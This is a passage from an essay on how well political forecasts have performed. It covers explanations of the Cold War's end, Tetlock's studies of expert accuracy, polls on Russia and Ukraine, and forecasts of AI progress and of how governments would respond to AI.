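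But Wohlforth gave this explanation after the event. Ray and Russett objected that realists had mostly expected a violent end, and said that Wohlforth admitted this. Weaker states also don't always retrench. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 despite having a far smaller economy, partly because its leaders expected their position to get worse. Wohlforth could plausibly answer that nuclear weapons make such a gamble much less attractive, but then much of the explanation is nuclear weapons rather than decline. He also conceded that realist theories are of little use for predicting timing.

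Other scholars thought Soviet decline left too much unexplained. Richard Ned Lebow argued that realists expect a state to protect its own territory above all, but that Gorbachev gave up Eastern Europe, which encouraged the Soviet republics to demand independence. Thomas Risse-Kappen thought the content of the new policy mattered most. Gorbachev's circle took up ideas about arms control and shared security that had come partly from the West, through contacts among scientists and other experts. Earlier Soviet leaders had known about the decline but had not acted on these ideas.

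Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, looked for evidence that could distinguish between the two explanations, material decline and new ideas. They examined Soviet conservatives, who felt the economic pressure but disliked the new ideas. If only believers in the new ideas had seen a need to retreat, the ideas would probably have been the cause. But many conservatives, and even many people in the military and defence industry, accepted that the country could not bear the costs of its position for long. Brooks and Wohlforth concluded that the new ideas largely reflected material decline. Robert English, in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, replied that they had neglected the influence of Gorbachev's "new thinkers".

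Given the evidence about conservatives, any Soviet leader of the late 1980s would probably have wanted to cut costs. But that evidence doesn't show that every leader would have given up control of Eastern Europe within a few months, or allowed competitive elections at home. Lebow (1999), in *The rise and fall of the Cold War in comparative perspective*, reached a similar view, treating structure, ideas, domestic politics and leaders as different approaches to one problem, most of which depend on the others. Scholars still disagreed in 2011. Wohlforth (2011), in *No one loves a realist explanation*, found that realist accounts had held up against new evidence, while Deudney and Ikenberry (2011), in *The end of the Cold War after 20 years*, saw no overall consensus and doubted that there would ever be one.

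Constructivism gained the most from this debate. Brooks and Wohlforth note that the end of the Cold War helped make it a major school in the 1990s. However, constructivists had not forecast the event, and much of their work on it is explanation after the fact.

### People who came close

Some people did foresee part of what happened. They differed over the outcome, the date and the manner.

| Forecaster | Outcome | Date | Expected manner |
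|---|---|---|---|
| Andrei Amalrik, Soviet dissident (1970) | The Soviet Union breaks up | Around 1984 | A war with China |
| Leszek Nowak, Polish philosopher (1979–84) | Communist rule ends | None | Larger and larger revolts force concessions |
| Randall Collins, American sociologist (1980) | The Soviet Union breaks up along the borders of its republics | Over the 21st and 22nd centuries | Overextension, then a military defeat or political crisis |
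| J. David Singer (1986) | The armed rivalry ends | 1988 | Revulsion at an American nuclear strike |
| John Mueller, American political scientist (1986) | The Cold War ends | "Eventually" | Soviet leaders give up costly revolutionary aims |

Singer predicted the date of the Cold War's end almost exactly but was badly wrong about how it would happen. He imagined that a clash over an aircraft would lead the United States to fire a nuclear missile at East Germany, and that the Soviet Union would respond with publicity instead of retaliation. Mueller came closest to foreseeing the peaceful end, though he gave neither a date nor a probability. Ray and Russett credit his success more to wisdom and common-sense reasoning about costs than to any explicit theory.

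Collins's forecast is the most useful to examine because he derived it from general principles, which Brzechczyn's *O dwóch prognozach upadku realnego socjalizmu* sets out in detail. In this theory, states expand when they have more people and output than their rivals, few neighbours, and good natural borders. A state surrounded by enemies tends to fragment, and an empire collapses when it can no longer afford military control. Collins thought Russia had grown for centuries from a protected position on the edge of Europe, but had lost that advantage by the 1950s, when it faced rivals on several sides.

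Collins's figures for the 1970s gave the Soviet bloc 478 million people, against 493 million in NATO countries and 960 million in China. NATO's output was $3,815 billion, or 3.7 times the bloc's $1,027 billion. Collins expected the break-up to accelerate after a defeat or political crisis, and the 15 Soviet republics to become the new states because they already had their own nominal governments.

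In his 1980 lectures, Collins was right about the break-up and the borders. He was also right that the crisis would begin at the centre. But he expected the process to last into the twenty-second century, and it took about two years. His theory could not explain why the break-up should begin in one decade rather than another, because the West had outproduced the Soviet bloc since the 1940s. He also didn't forecast that Moscow would first make peace with Washington and give up Eastern Europe without a fight.

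Nowak's forecast is a further reason for caution. Collins saw rivalry between states as the main cause and ruled out a popular revolution, whereas Nowak gave that role to the struggle between rulers and citizens. Nowak expected each revolt to win concessions, rulers to tighten control again, and the next revolt to be larger, until one was so large that the rulers had to begin with concessions instead of repression. This pattern fits Poland well, from the protests of 1956 to the Solidarity strikes of 1980, but Nowak's theory is nearly the opposite of Collins's, so the fall of communism can't confirm both.

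For this reason, Wohlforth (1998) argued in *Reality Check* that a theorist should get credit for predicting an outcome only if it happened the way the theory describes. Collins partly passes this test, because the costs of empire did matter. But he may also have been lucky. People had been predicting the fall of the Soviet regime since 1917, and with enough forecasts some were bound to look good. In *re*, a post to an academic mailing list, the sociologist Sanderson (1995) confirmed that Collins had made the prediction but thought it might have been "a piece of luck".

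### Hidden preferences

The economist Timur Kuran offered a reason why even a correct theory might not predict when a government will fall. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) made the argument months before the Berlin Wall fell. People who dislike their government often hide it while the opposition looks weak, because speaking out is dangerous. Kuran called this preference falsification. It leads outsiders, officials and the citizens themselves to think the government is much stronger than it is. But pretending is also a burden, as Kuran explained in an interview with Yascha Mounk, so people may stop once enough others have.

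Suppose ten citizens would each protest if enough others already were, and the numbers they require are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The person who needs nobody goes out alone. Everyone else needs at least two others, so the protest stops at one. Now suppose one of the two people who need two others becomes slightly braver and needs only one. That person joins, which makes two protesters and brings out the person who needs two, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting.

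A visitor would have seen almost the same country before and after this change, with one protester and nine quiet citizens. Even a secret survey that measured everyone's threshold to within one person could not have distinguished the two cases. Kuran's theory therefore gives a forecaster good reason to doubt that a quiet dictatorship is stable, but no way to predict the month in which it will fall.

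The argument fits the crowds in Leipzig and Prague in 1989, which within weeks grew too large for the police to handle. It explains much less about the missile treaty or Gorbachev's decision not to use troops in Eastern Europe, because a few people at the top made those choices. It also does not excuse a forecaster who gave a Soviet collapse no chance, because if a government's support may be mostly pretence, the chance of sudden change in any year is small but well above zero.

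### How much one missed event can prove

Suppose someone had asked forecasters every January from 1947 to 1989 for the probability that the Cold War would end that year. If 1989 counts as the year it ended, a forecaster who always said 0% would have been right 42 times out of 43, with an average Brier score of 0.0233. One who always said 3% would have scored 0.0228, which is hardly better, so the score barely distinguishes someone who thought the end was possible from someone who never considered it.

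A forecaster who took notice of Gorbachev, saying 3% until 1985 and 20% from 1986, would have done better, with a score of 0.0185. This seems a fairer standard than Gaddis's, because it requires scholars to respond to evidence, not to name the year in advance. Singer recalls that more people came to expect change during Gorbachev's first year. But scholars had some reason to distrust the signs in 1986, because relations had also improved in the mid-1950s and early 1970s. A forecaster who had also gone to 20% for eight years during those earlier thaws would have scored 0.0258, worse than the one who always said 0%.

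The failure is therefore weak evidence of how often the field's forecasts are wrong. But it counts against anyone who was confident that the rivalry would last for decades or end in war, and against theorists who claimed that such a retreat was impossible. How strongly it counts against realism depends on how likely realists thought a peaceful retreat was, and they had not given a probability.

A single event can provide many tests if theorists specify what their theories imply about each stage. Brooks and Wohlforth's study of Soviet conservatives, for example, tested a claim about who would favour retreat and why. Wohlforth complained in 1998 that scholars rarely made such implications explicit, so the many new documents could not settle their arguments. He wanted them to clarify their claims before archives released more.

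## How accurate experts and scholars have been when scored

In the mid-1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking people who analysed politics and economics for a living to give probabilities for future events, which he later compared with what happened. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the best-known evidence on how well experts forecast world politics.

### Expert Political Judgment

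Most questions had three possible outcomes, and experts rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10, as Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*, notes on the book. For example, a government might lose ground at the next election, hold its position or strengthen it. WNYC Studios reported that 284 experts had made more than 82,000 predictions by 2003. Dan Gardner and Tetlock gave the number as 28,000 in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), probably because they counted the three ratings on each question as one prediction.

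Tetlock compared the experts with two simple rules: guessing at random, which he likened to a chimpanzee throwing darts, and predicting more of the same. The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than predicting more of the same. Formal statistical models were more accurate than the experts and both rules.

Some experts did much better than others, and the difference lay in how they thought. Tetlock called the better forecasters foxes and the others hedgehogs, after a line of Greek poetry in which the fox knows many things and the hedgehog one big thing. Hedgehogs applied one big idea to many subjects and often called outcomes certain or impossible. Foxes combined several ideas, looked for information in more places and were less sure of themselves. Foxes were more accurate than random guessing and sometimes more accurate than a rule that always predicted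 more of the same, while hedgehogs were less accurate than both.

An expert who knows a good deal can still score worse than chance. Suppose an expert puts 90% on one of three outcomes and 5% on each of the others, and the favoured outcome happens 60% of the time. A random guesser would be right only 33% of the time. But the expert's average Brier score per outcome, where lower is better, is 0.232, while giving each outcome one chance in three scores 0.222. If the same expert had said 60%, 20% and 20%, the score would have been 0.187. Overconfidence alone can therefore explain how the hedgehogs could score worse than chance.

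The two groups did not differ in political ideology, qualifications or access to secret information. A realist who also considers domestic politics and admits doubt can therefore be a fox. Tetlock's result is a reason to distrust anyone who forecasts confidently from a single school, but it doesn't show which school is wrong.

People often exaggerate this result. According to Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024), the book showed that specialists had trouble beating both well-informed people from other fields and base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. They say it did not show that experts forecast no better than chimpanzees, and it contained no evidence about forecasts more than five years ahead. Tetlock is partly to blame for the exaggeration, since he and Gardner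 wrote in 2011 that the predictive value of doctorates and professorships was "disconcertingly close to zero". But they were comparing professors with attentive readers of good newspapers, who already know a lot.

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, then ran a much larger test, a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015 with five teams and a control group. Most questions were about events between a month and a year ahead, according to Kokotajlo's *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019). Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team. In *Full Marks from The Economist*, Good Judgment, the company that grew out of that team, gives the totals as 500 questions and over a million forecasts.

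The team found that some volunteers, whom it called superforecasters, were consistently more accurate than the rest. Tetlock and colleagues estimated that selecting such people improved accuracy by 25–40% and that training improved it by 8–12%. This is good evidence that political forecasting is a skill and that people without a career in international relations can have it. It is much weaker evidence about forecasting power transitions, which take decades.

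### Forecasts scored after 25 years

Tetlock had also asked a few longer-range questions. In 1988, he asked 13 forecasters for the chance that each of 21 countries would declare itself a nuclear power, after at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, another 34 forecasters answered the same question about a similar list. The 1997 group also judged the likelihood of 40 secessions and border changes, such as a border change between Russia and Ukraine. Tetlock and colleagues scored all the answers in 2022.

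The specialists, meaning people who had worked on the topic professionally, did better on nuclear weapons, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 for everyone else. They had no advantage on borders and secession, scoring 0.097 against 0.092.

| Topic and period | Specialists | Others | Always predicting no change | Always predicting the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
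| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

The base-rate rule in the last column had an unfair advantage, because Tetlock and colleagues gave it the true frequency of events in each period. Both groups still beat it on both topics at 10 and 25 years. So people can forecast these topics 25 years ahead, at least when change is slow and there is a list of plausible candidates.

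India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. On average, specialists had given each of the three a 71% to 75% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons within 25 years, while the others had given 51% to 54%. When specialists put a country above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others.

But the samples were very small. Only 4 of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were nuclear specialists. Nine of the 34 specialised in borders and secession. The reported averages imply that about half of the nuclear specialists' advantage at 25 years came from just three countries. The significance test also overstates the evidence, because it treats a country's 5-, 10- and 25-year results as separate cases even though the periods overlap. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and their scale made them choose between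 0% and 10% for unlikely events. They chose 0% on 65% of the questions.

In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues discuss the political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation for the difference between the two topics. He suggested that expertise helps most when events follow a regular pattern that outsiders don't know. A state that wants a bomb must take well-understood technical steps, and specialists know which states have the means and the motive. Borders change for many reasons, and few people are experts on both Sudan and the Caucasus. If Treisman is right, specialists should be more useful for forecasting which states can build the most advanced AI than for forecasting whether one state's lead will cause a war, because building advanced AI depends on chips, electricity and engineers.

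Another commentator, Etel Solingen, thought the non-specialists had reasoned too much like realists. A realist would expect states with dangerous neighbours and enough technology to want their own bomb. The non-specialists gave higher probabilities than the specialists to Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Egypt, Iraq and Saudi Arabia, none of which built one. But they also gave higher probabilities to the 12 candidates that would have worried a realist less, averaging 8% against the specialists' 4%. They may just have known less and spread their probabilities more widely.

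Specialists in nuclear weapons also made forecasts that were more consistent across time periods. If a country has a 10% chance of going nuclear in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Most people who began with 10% or more raised their forecasts too little for longer periods, and the nuclear specialists came closest to the formula. Averaging many people's forecasts also helped, particularly at 25 years.

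### Rare catastrophes

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Specialists in nuclear weapons said 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, while the others said 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists were more accurate, scoring 0.01 against the others' 0.06 (lower is better).

Tetlock and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this. If a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73. Whenever experts take a danger less seriously than other people do, they look more accurate every year until it happens. Twenty-five years without a nuclear war is also weak evidence that the danger was small. If the risk had been 5% a year, the world would still have had a 28% chance of avoiding one for that long.

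They recommend a logarithmic score for such questions. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If the event occurs, the Brier score penalizes a forecast of 0.1% almost as much as a forecast of 1% (0.998 against 0.980), while the logarithmic penalties are 6.9 and 4.6. This gives forecasters a better reason to think hard about small probabilities. But we can't use any scoring rule to determine who is right about a catastrophe that hasn't happened, including a great-power war over AI.

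### Two polls about Ukraine

Tetlock's forecasters were a mixed group, whereas the Teaching, Research, and International Policy (TRIP) project at the College of William & Mary in Virginia polls scholars of international relations. It twice asked them whether Russia would use force in Ukraine, each time shortly before Russia did.

The first poll ran from 24 to 27 February 2014 and asked whether Russian forces would intervene in response to Ukraine's political crisis. Only 14% of 905 scholars said yes, but by 28 February Russian forces controlled the airport at Sevastopol. The political scientist Erik Voeten broke down the answers by school of thought on the website Good Authority. Scholars who belonged to no school did slightly better than the rest, closely followed by realists. Liberals, including liberal institutionalists, were very unlikely to foresee the intervention and very likely to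 answer a firm "no". Many constructivists chose "don't know".

Specialists in security or in Russia did better than others, while scholars at the 25 top-ranked institutions did worst. Among liberals and constructivists, 15% of the 87 who studied international law or organisations foresaw the intervention, compared with only 7% of the 150 who did not study them. Voeten speculated that the assumptions of a school of thought may mislead scholars most when they write about subjects outside their own field.

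This is one of the few direct comparisons between the schools, and it rests on a single event. Voeten noted that a group of conspiracy theorists who saw military intervention behind every crisis would have looked clairvoyant. Realists might have the same advantage whenever the answer turns out to be war. To test them fairly, TRIP would also have to count crises where they expected force and none came. A yes-or-no question also doesn't record how likely each scholar thought the event was. If all 905 scholars had put the chance at 40%, all of them should have answered "no".

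In the second poll, open from 16 December 2021 to 31 January 2022, TRIP asked scholars whether Russia would, in the next year, use force against Ukrainian troops or in parts of Ukraine where it was not already operating. Of the 378 who answered, 211 (56%) said yes, 20% said no and 24% said they did not know, as Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues report in *TRIP Snap Poll 16 Report* (2022). Russia began its full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022.

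The scholars' question in December 2021 was much easier than the one in 2014. When the 2014 poll opened, Russia had not yet sent troops to seize Ukrainian territory, and Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, had fled Kyiv only days before. By the time of the later poll, Russia had held Crimea for more than seven years and was massing troops near the border. On 3 December the Washington Post had reported American intelligence about a planned offensive with 175,000 troops. The question was also broadly worded, so even a limited clash with Ukrainian forces at any point in the following year would have counted. Marginal Revolution, an economics blog, pointed this out and complained that the regional specialists, of whom 36 out of 60 said yes, were well behind two newspaper reporters.

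The public did about as well as the scholars. The Washington Times (2022) reported that 47% of the 4,428 American adults in a YouGov poll on 24 January expected Russia to invade. Euronews (2022) reported that majorities in six of the seven EU countries surveyed in late January expected an invasion that year. The public's questions were harder because they asked about an invasion, not just any use of force. But the public answered in late January, when the warnings were louder, and some of the scholars had answered in December. The polls don't show that either group knew more.

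Scholars did distinguish between crises. TRIP asked the other half of its sample whether China would use force against Taiwan in the next year. Only 11% said yes, and China did not attack. Donovan (2019), in *Scholarly (Over)confidence and Global Predictions*, lists other successes from TRIP's polls. In 2015, for example, 72% thought violent confrontation in the South China Sea was unlikely before 2020, and 76% expected Greece to keep the euro. Most scholars were right both times, but they were predicting that things would stay roughly as they were.

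Scholars' confidence is harder to defend, because some of the confident ones must be badly wrong. TRIP asked them to estimate the chance of war between the United States and China, Russia or North Korea within ten years, and to say how sure they were. Of the 11 who saw no chance of war, 10 were more confident than not, as were 9 of the 10 who put the average chance above eight out of ten.

### The records of Mearsheimer and Yan

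Few theorists have published enough forecasts to be judged individually. John Mearsheimer, an American realist, is an exception. In his 1990 article "Back to the Future", he warned that Europe would probably become much less stable after the Cold War. He thought that once the superpowers had left, Germany would feel insecure without nuclear weapons and would have good reason to build them. Germany has not built any, and the specialists in Tetlock's study had given it a 6% chance of building them within 25 years.

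In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, Poast defends Mearsheimer's 1990 article. Mearsheimer stated in his first footnote that his argument assumed NATO would dissolve. NATO expanded instead, and Western and Central European powers stayed at peace with one another, so Poast considers the forecast quite accurate. That is too generous, because a forecast is untested if its condition never came about. Mearsheimer also argued that NATO would probably not survive without a Soviet threat to hold it together, which was wrong.

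His record on Ukraine is more mixed. In 1993 he argued that Ukraine should keep the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil, because nothing else would reliably deter a Russian attack. He thought Ukraine was unlikely to hand them to Russia, but it had done so by 1996. His warning about a Russian attack has held up much better than his forecast about the weapons. In 2014 he blamed the Crimea crisis on NATO's expansion and dismissed the idea that Vladimir Putin might go on to conquer all of Ukraine or its eastern part. The following year he predicted that Western policy would end with Ukraine in ruins. The 2022 invasion contradicted his claim about Putin's aims, but his supporters say the destruction bears out his 2015 prediction.

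The claim about Putin also conflicts with Mearsheimer's own theory, as Karkour (2026) argues in *Public intellectual and the prison of theory*. Mearsheimer's offensive realism holds that great powers almost always want more power and will use force to get it when the likely losses are acceptable. Applied directly, the theory implies that Russia would take more of Ukraine if it saw a good opportunity. Mearsheimer was wrong about Putin, and his theory was closer to the truth, though this is only one case.

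Tetlock argues in *Tracking Forecasting Accuracy of Geopolitical Schools of Thought* (2024) that how well a particular realist forecasts reveals little about whether realism is true, because a theory predicts what will happen if everything else stays the same, and in world politics it almost never does. The forecasts do show how far to trust that person's claims about what a policy will achieve. His argument seems right for individuals, who may apply a theory badly or ignore it, but it is less convincing for whole schools. If hundreds of realists beat hundreds of institutionalists over many varied questions, the result would be hard to explain unless realism had helped. Nobody has collected such a record, though Tetlock has proposed bets between rival schools that would begin one.

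Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University in Beijing, also a realist, has gone further than most by scoring his own predictions. His 2013 book *Inertia of History* made 298 predictions about the world of 2023. In an article translated in The East is Read's *Yan Xuetong*, he said he could check 296 of them and scored 243.5 as correct, or 82.3%. He gave himself half a point for predicting that China and the United States would have the most internet users, because India had overtaken the United States. Yan considers anything above 65% proof that his methods are scientifically sound, and compares his result with weather forecasts, which he says are about 90% accurate two days ahead.

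Like the 90% claimed for Bueno de Mesquita's model, this figure means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. Suppose 210 of them each had a 95% chance of coming true and the other 86 had a 50% chance. Someone with no special insight would expect to get 242.5 right. Yan comes close to admitting this when he writes that accurate predictions which match mainstream opinion contribute very little. He also gave no probabilities, so his predictions cannot be given a Brier score, and he did not compare his results with a simple rule such as always predicting "no change".

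Most of Yan's errors concerned the second half of the decade. He overestimated China's growth, which he puts down partly to national pride. He also expected Japan, South Korea and the Philippines to seek better relations as China grew stronger, which realists call bandwagoning. Instead, they became less cooperative, and several of China's neighbours moved closer to Washington, which realists call balancing. Yan still recommends relying on realism for the next decade and avoiding liberalism and constructivism. His results can't support that advice, because he did not score a liberal or constructivist forecast of the same events.

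### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have nearly caught up with professional forecasters. Metaculus regularly compares a team of its professionals with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals won by an average of only 0.26 points per question in the summer of 2026, down from 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in the spring of 2026. On Metaculus' logarithmic scale, a lead of 20 points means the professionals put about 22% more probability on what happened, while a lead of 0.26 points means they put about a quarter of 1% more.

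The summer difference was far too small to distinguish from chance, though that doesn't prove the two sides were equally accurate. Individual professionals took the top four places when Metaculus ranked people and bots together. Choosing good bots mattered a great deal, since a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its test for AI systems. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks its main advantage is speed, which lets it look up base rates and do detailed analysis where a person would have to rely on judgement. For example, one system read Ethiopian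 election results in Amharic to answer a single question.

None of these results is for geopolitics alone, and the contests mostly cover events only months away. Being better at finding base rates should also matter less when there are few past cases, as with a change in power between two nuclear-armed states. AI systems may still be useful to officials who need to know what would make a war or a treaty more likely, because they can estimate the effects of hundreds of possible sanctions, threats and offers far faster than a panel of experts can. But governments will try only a few of these policies, so most of the estimates will never be scored.

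## Forecasts about AI and world politics, compared with events

Forecasting the geopolitics of AI requires judging both how fast AI will improve and how states will respond, and a mistake about one can look like a mistake about the other. If the US government hasn't taken over an AI company by 2029, a forecaster who expected it to may have misjudged the government, or only how fast AI would improve. So far, most people have underestimated AI progress, while the best-known forecasts about governments predicted more action than governments have taken.

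### How fast AI improved

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked about dangers from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the institute's scores for 38 of the 172 questions. Four of the 38 concerned AI's results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes of these four a probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. AI reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and specialists 8.6%.

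If each of the four is treated as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' average probabilities have a Brier score of about 0.82 and the specialists' about 0.58, both far worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. But the rapid improvement of large language models decided all four questions, so the misses are closer to one large error than to four independent ones.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a rule that assumed no change or one that continued the current trend. People can also overestimate new technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the specialists' was 0.60 million. Superforecasters expected less change than specialists in both fields, which made their forecasts more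 accurate on carbon capture and less accurate on AI. The institute also found no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term catastrophes, so we can't use the scores to decide whose fears about AI to trust.

More recent forecasts were also too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with events. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as things they promised in six months generally took six to eighteen. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

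The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. In August 2025, he had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

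Todd gives two reasons for his low forecasts. AI had begun improving faster in 2024, and he assumed a pace between that trend and the older, slower one. He also misjudged how steady progress appears on a percentage scale. When a score is low, steady progress tends to multiply it, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects the next step to add another two points will forecast a score that is far too low.

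Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and he had argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so he has some stake in the result. Shorter-term forecasts have done better. Epoch AI's *How Well Did Forecasters Predict 2025 AI Progress* compares forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the score was 40.7%. The clearest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Well-informed people can apparently forecast scores on most benchmarks a year ahead, though hacking matters more to governments than most of the other skills tested.

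Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Anyone who used benchmark scores to measure national power would have expected the balance of power between countries to shift much sooner.

### Dated claims about governments

Two works make unusually specific predictions about how states will respond to AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024 and predicted in its chapter *IV. The Project* that there would be a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company and its Chinese rival.

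A detailed story will almost always be wrong somewhere. If six events in it each had an independent 70% chance, all six would happen only 12% of the time. It is fairer to score the events one by one, and to take into account that the story follows the course its authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median estimate.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) compared Aschenbrenner's forecasts with events and found that most of those about computing and electricity had held up by May 2026, but most of the political ones had not. The table below scores six claims against events up to early December 2026.

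| Claim | Events | Verdict | Had a school implied it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US starts a government AGI project by 2027–28 (Aschenbrenner) | Defence contracts and a voluntary accord, but no project | Pending | Realism implied close state involvement, but not what form it would take |
| Open models fade and the US keeps a lasting lead (Aschenbrenner) | Chinese open models are a few months behind | Contradicted | Realism implied the opposite, since rivals copy what works |
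| The US tightens its chip controls (Aschenbrenner, as Dubach reads him) | Looser in 2025, tighter in November 2026 | Too vague to score | Realism |
| China starts to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | Chinese companies still release competing models | Contradicted, as far as outsiders can tell | Realism, but without a date |
| Under chip controls, China's best models are six months behind in mid-2026 (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | Three to six months behind | Roughly borne out | No school implied a number |
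| China steals a leading US model in February 2027 (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | The date has not arrived | Pending | Realism, but without a date |

Realism appears most often in the last column because both works assume a race for power between states. That doesn't make it the best theory for forecasting, since it included no dates and was compatible with several outcomes that didn't happen.

### The American government project

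Aschenbrenner argued that a private company could not protect superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, from Chinese spies, and that no government would leave such a weapon to a chief executive. He expected scientists, executives and officials to gradually agree that AGI was close. After a frightening demonstration, such as an AI hacking critical systems on its own, Washington would act suddenly, as it had over Covid in March 2020. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

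None of this had happened by December 2026, though some officials wanted it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites a formal recommendation for a "Manhattan Project" from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Dubach adds that a November 2025 presidential order on AI for science used the same comparison but created nothing like the Manhattan Project.

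The government has instead been a customer of AI companies and, lately, a light-touch supervisor. Donald Trump and leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026 (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). Under the accord, six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

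*An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable*, a post published a month after Aschenbrenner's essay, predicted something close to this. It accepted that AGI would soon arrive and matter greatly in war, but compared it to electricity. Every tank factory depends on electricity, yet governments buy it, because they can keep a weapon secret by guarding the last few steps of making it. Similarly, if an AI model needs secret data and special tools before an army can use it, the army can guard those and leave the model in private hands. One reader objected that AI, unlike electricity, has a bottleneck in its chips and giant data centres, much as nuclear weapons have one in enriched uranium. The reader argued that a government could use that bottleneck to shut a rival out, and would then have to stop the rival from stealing the finished model.

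Events so far favour the electricity comparison, but Aschenbrenner's forecast has two years left to run, and he worded it loosely. He wrote that the project might not involve nationalisation, and that the government's relationship with AI companies might resemble its relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. On that reading, the Pentagon's $200 million contract with Anthropic is already a step towards the project. He also gave the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 as a model for how they might agree to merge, so his supporters could count the 2026 accord too. A stricter test would be whether, by the end of 2028, the government directs the training of new models at two or more of the leading companies.

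*AI 2027* was more cautious about Washington's role. In its story, the Pentagon starts to hire the leading company for cyber work and data analysis in late 2026, and early the next year the president decides against nationalising it for the time being. The Pentagon was using Anthropic's models well before late 2026, so that part came true early. Neither work predicted the dispute that followed. As Dubach recounts in *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*, Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary labelled the company a supply chain risk.

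Waltz's version of realism can't describe this dispute between a company and a president, because it treats the state as a single actor. A realist would expect a government in a race with China to keep its best supplier or force it to obey. Theories that account for politics within the state can at least describe the dispute, though liberal institutionalists hadn't predicted it either.

### China, chips and stolen models

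In *AI 2027*, China's leader commits fully to AI in mid-2026. Chinese companies must immediately start sharing what they know, and over the following year their best researchers merge into one group, with a huge data centre at a nuclear power station. In reality, DeepSeek and Alibaba were still releasing separate models in mid-2026. Chinese companies could be sharing research secretly, but a merger of all the leading teams would be hard to hide.

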